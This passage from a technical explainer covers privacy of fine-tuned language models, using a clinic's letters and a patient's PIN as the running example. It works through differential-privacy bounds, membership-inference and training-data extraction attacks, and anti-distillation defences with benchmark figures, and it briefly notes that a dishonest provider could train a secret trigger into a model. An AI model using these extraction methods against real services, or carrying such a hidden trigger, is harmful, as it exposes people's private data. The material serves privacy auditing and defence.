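*Beyond Indistinguishability*, from April 2026, warns that aggressively removing near-duplicates could make the leak worse, because the remaining texts become more distinctive. It found that very distinctive text was easy to extract, as was repetitive boilerplate. The concern is reasonable, but it is inferred from which texts were vulnerable. The experiments didn't compare models trained with and without the near-duplicates.

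### Differentially private fine-tuning

Differential privacy limits the influence of every record, including those with secrets that nobody noticed. A training method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

If ε is 0, the record has no effect. If ε is 2, changing the record can make an outcome at most 7.4 times as likely. If ε is 8, the limit is almost 3,000 times.

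The usual training method is DP-SGD. At each step, it computes how each example alone would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total before updating the model. The model can still learn a habit that appears in hundreds of letters, but the noise mostly hides a detail from a single letter. The model also learns less about uncommon but useful cases, such as a rare blood disorder.

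The guarantee covers anything someone computes from the finished model, including its text, its scores and any student model trained on them. It doesn't weaken as outsiders send more queries. DP-SGD provides a slightly looser guarantee, with a small extra allowance called δ, which the next calculation leaves out.

### What ε means for a PIN

Suppose Mrs Adeyemi's PIN appears in only one letter and all N = 10,000 PINs are equally likely. Changing her PIN changes one record, so an attacker is at most e^ε times as likely to guess 4471 when it is her PIN as when her PIN is any one of the other 9,999.

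The same holds for every possible guess. Let P be the attacker's average chance of being right. The wrong guesses have a total probability of 1 − P, spread over N − 1 times as many combinations of true PIN and guess, so

P ≤ e^ε (1 − P) / (N − 1)

which rearranges to

P ≤ e^ε / (e^ε + N − 1)

For an attacker with m guesses, the same argument gives a limit of m·e^ε / (m·e^ε + N − m).

| ε | Highest chance with one guess | Highest chance with five guesses |
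|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.37% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 23% | 60% |

An ε of 2 protects the PIN well even on a portal that allows five attempts, but an ε of 8, which researchers often use in experiments, guarantees very little.

The limits also rise if the PIN appears in more than one letter. With two letters, ε effectively doubles, and the 23% limit becomes 99.9%. Some papers define ε by adding or removing a record, rather than replacing one. Replacing a record takes one removal and one addition, so an ε of 8 in those papers could be as much as 16 under the definition used here.

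Differential privacy limits how much the model improves a guess, but some guesses are good to begin with. If one patient in ten chooses 1234, an attacker who guesses it will be right 10% of the time without the model. The general formula in *Beyond Indistinguishability* replaces N with 1 divided by the starting probability. At ε = 2, the attacker's confidence in 1234 could rise from 10% to 45%.

### How well attacks do against private models

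These limits hold even against an attacker who knows the other 7,999 letters, has the teacher's weights and makes the best possible use of them. Real attackers usually learn much less than the limits allow.

In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker who sees only text generated by the teacher. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on film reviews, news articles and pairs of sentences, and added each canary 12 times. The model then generated a synthetic version of each dataset. The strongest attack counted pairs of neighbouring words in the synthetic text and used the counts to check whether a canary was unusually probable.

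| Dataset | AUC without privacy | AUC at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| News articles | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.53 | 0.49 |

At ε = 8, the attack did no better than guessing, and the synthetic text was just as useful. A classifier was 91.6% accurate when trained on the private synthetic film reviews, 91.5% when trained on the non-private synthetic reviews, and 92.3% when trained on the real ones. But telling a good review from a bad one is an easy task, and the usefulness of a clinic's letters depends much more on the kind of detail that the noise removes.

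The attack failed partly because it was weak. On the sentence pairs, it barely beat guessing even when the model was trained without differential privacy. The formal guarantee doesn't explain the failure, because with 12 copies of each canary, ε is effectively 96, which allows almost any leak. An attacker who saw the unprotected model's probabilities had an AUC above 0.99 for the same canaries, so the failure of an attack that used only text is weak evidence that a server could safely return probabilities.

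A better attack on the synthetic text may also exist. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) train a second language model on the synthetic text and test that model for the canaries. Their method can detect slight changes spread across the whole dataset, and they found it significantly more sensitive than the word-pair attack. Their main results are for models trained without differential privacy, so they don't show whether the attack would work at ε = 8.

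*Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* tested fine-tuned models against attackers who can see output probabilities. It fine-tuned Pythia-1B on six datasets using four methods, then ran membership inference attacks that compare the fine-tuned model with a reference model. The table shows the attacks' average AUC.

| Attacker's reference model | Private data | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
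|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on similar data | Unlike the pretraining data | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Fine-tuned on similar data | Like the pretraining data | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Base model | Unlike the pretraining data | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Base model | Like the pretraining data | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

At ε = 8, an outsider with only the base model could learn almost nothing about membership, but a neighbouring practice with thousands of similar letters of its own could learn considerably more.

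However, the top two scores at ε = 0.1 are higher than the guarantee should allow. Swapping a training text with an outside one can change any probability by a factor of at most e^0.2, which caps the AUC at about 0.55 if δ is negligible. Some of the measured success must therefore come from other effects, such as differences between the two sets of texts or choosing the best of several attack settings. The same effects may inflate the scores at ε = 8.

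The audit also measured the exposure of planted canaries. At ε = 0.1, it was about 1.44 bits, the average for a secret that the model hasn't learned.

Some private training methods protected the training data better than others for the same quality. On German Wikipedia articles at ε = 8, LoRA reached a perplexity of 14.27 with an AUC of 0.77, while training all the weights reached 14.60 with an AUC of 0.82. On computer code, both methods reached a perplexity of 4.8, but the AUC was 0.60 for LoRA and 0.83 for full training.

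### Measuring extraction directly

*Beyond Indistinguishability* argues that neither differential privacy nor a failed membership attack shows that a text is hard to extract. Both concern how much a record changed the model, whereas extraction depends on how likely the model is to write the text. The paper proposes measuring the attacker's effort instead. A service is (l, b)-inextractable if an attacker would need at least 2^b attempts, on average, to make it write any protected passage of l tokens.

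To estimate b, the clinic runs the teacher over a protected text and notes the rank r of each true next token. Some services let users restrict sampling to the k most likely tokens. If k equals r, the true token is the least likely of those that remain, so its probability can't exceed 1/r. Raising the temperature brings it close to that limit. The highest probability of extracting the whole passage is therefore

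p = 1/r₁ × 1/r₂ × … × 1/r_l

and b is −log₂ p. The four digits of Mrs Adeyemi's PIN had ranks 2, 1, 1 and 1, which gives p = ½ and b = 1. The teacher would normally write the PIN a quarter of the time, so control over sampling could double the attacker's chance.

The estimate assumes that the real preceding text is the best prompt. In the paper's tests, the full preceding text worked better than any other prompt, including heavily optimised ones. But a dishonest provider can train a model to respond to a secret request, and the estimate would miss that.

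The paper reports tests of several defences on passages from books in Llama-3.1-8B's pretraining data. An attacker allowed about 4.3 billion attempts (b = 32) could extract 20% of the passages. Instruction tuning, followed by further training to discourage verbatim copying, reduced this to 0.4%. Also limiting what the service returned reduced it to 0.03%. The results are encouraging, but a company would have to repeat the test on its own fine-tuning data.

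Differential privacy also reduced extraction from a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Enron emails. But lowering ε didn't reduce extraction by orders of magnitude, especially for passages of only 10 tokens, which are still longer than a four-digit PIN.

Li, Wang and colleagues propose a defence against their own attack on instruction–response pairs. They say the defence changes the model's performance by no more than 3%.

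### Protecting the skill

Differential privacy is designed to let a model learn what many records have in common, so it won't stop a competitor from copying the clinic's way of writing letters. Anti-distillation methods try to prevent such copying by changing the model's answers so that other models trained on them learn less.

In their October 2026 benchmark, Liu and colleagues tested ten defences, including three of this kind. The teacher was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, and each 7-billion-parameter student learned from 1,000 queries. The table shows the students' average accuracy on six tests.

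| How the student learns | No defence | Antidistillation Sampling | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates answers to a fixed set of questions | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| Imitates answers to questions the attacker generates | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| Learns to prefer the teacher's answers to its own | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

The largest drop was 3.5 points, and two of the nine students did slightly better with the defence than without it.

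Three other defences look for suspicious queries. Two flagged every batch of attacker-generated questions but only 0% and 5% of the batches from the fixed set. The third caught almost nothing and wrongly flagged one of the four harmless batches. A competitor who sends the clinic realistic lab results would be especially hard to spot. A strict query limit is also hard to set, because Nie and colleagues' student models needed only 2,000 solutions, and a practice that orders 20 letters a day would reach that number in 100 days.

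The remaining four defences are meant to prove afterwards that someone's model is a copy, but none worked reliably. One produced overwhelming statistical evidence against a student model that had trained on unmarked answers. Another was supposed to rank copied models above unrelated ones, but did so only 17% of the time.

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report larger effects in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*. They add a small network, called an adapter, that adjusts the teacher's logits. During training, they make a practice student worse at imitating the teacher, then train the adapter to move the teacher's probabilities towards that student's predictions. A second objective keeps the teacher close to its original behaviour. The trained adapter increases text generation time by about 22%.

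The tests used GSM8K, with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student. They also included an attacker who discards the 20% of solutions to which the student's base model assigns the lowest probability.

| Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Student's accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 89.7% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| 83.5% | 50.8% | 54.0% |
| 79.2% | 47.3% | 51.8% |
| 65.1% | 34.2% | 44.6% |

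At the mildest setting, the adapter did better than Antidistillation Sampling, whose student scored 61.0% for the same teacher accuracy. But stronger protection makes the teacher much less accurate. Between the first and last rows, the teacher loses 24.6 points and the student loses 21.3, or only 11.8 if the attacker filters the solutions. At those settings, the company would harm its customers more than its competitor. Dao and colleagues haven't tested attackers who paraphrase the solutions or check them for errors before training.
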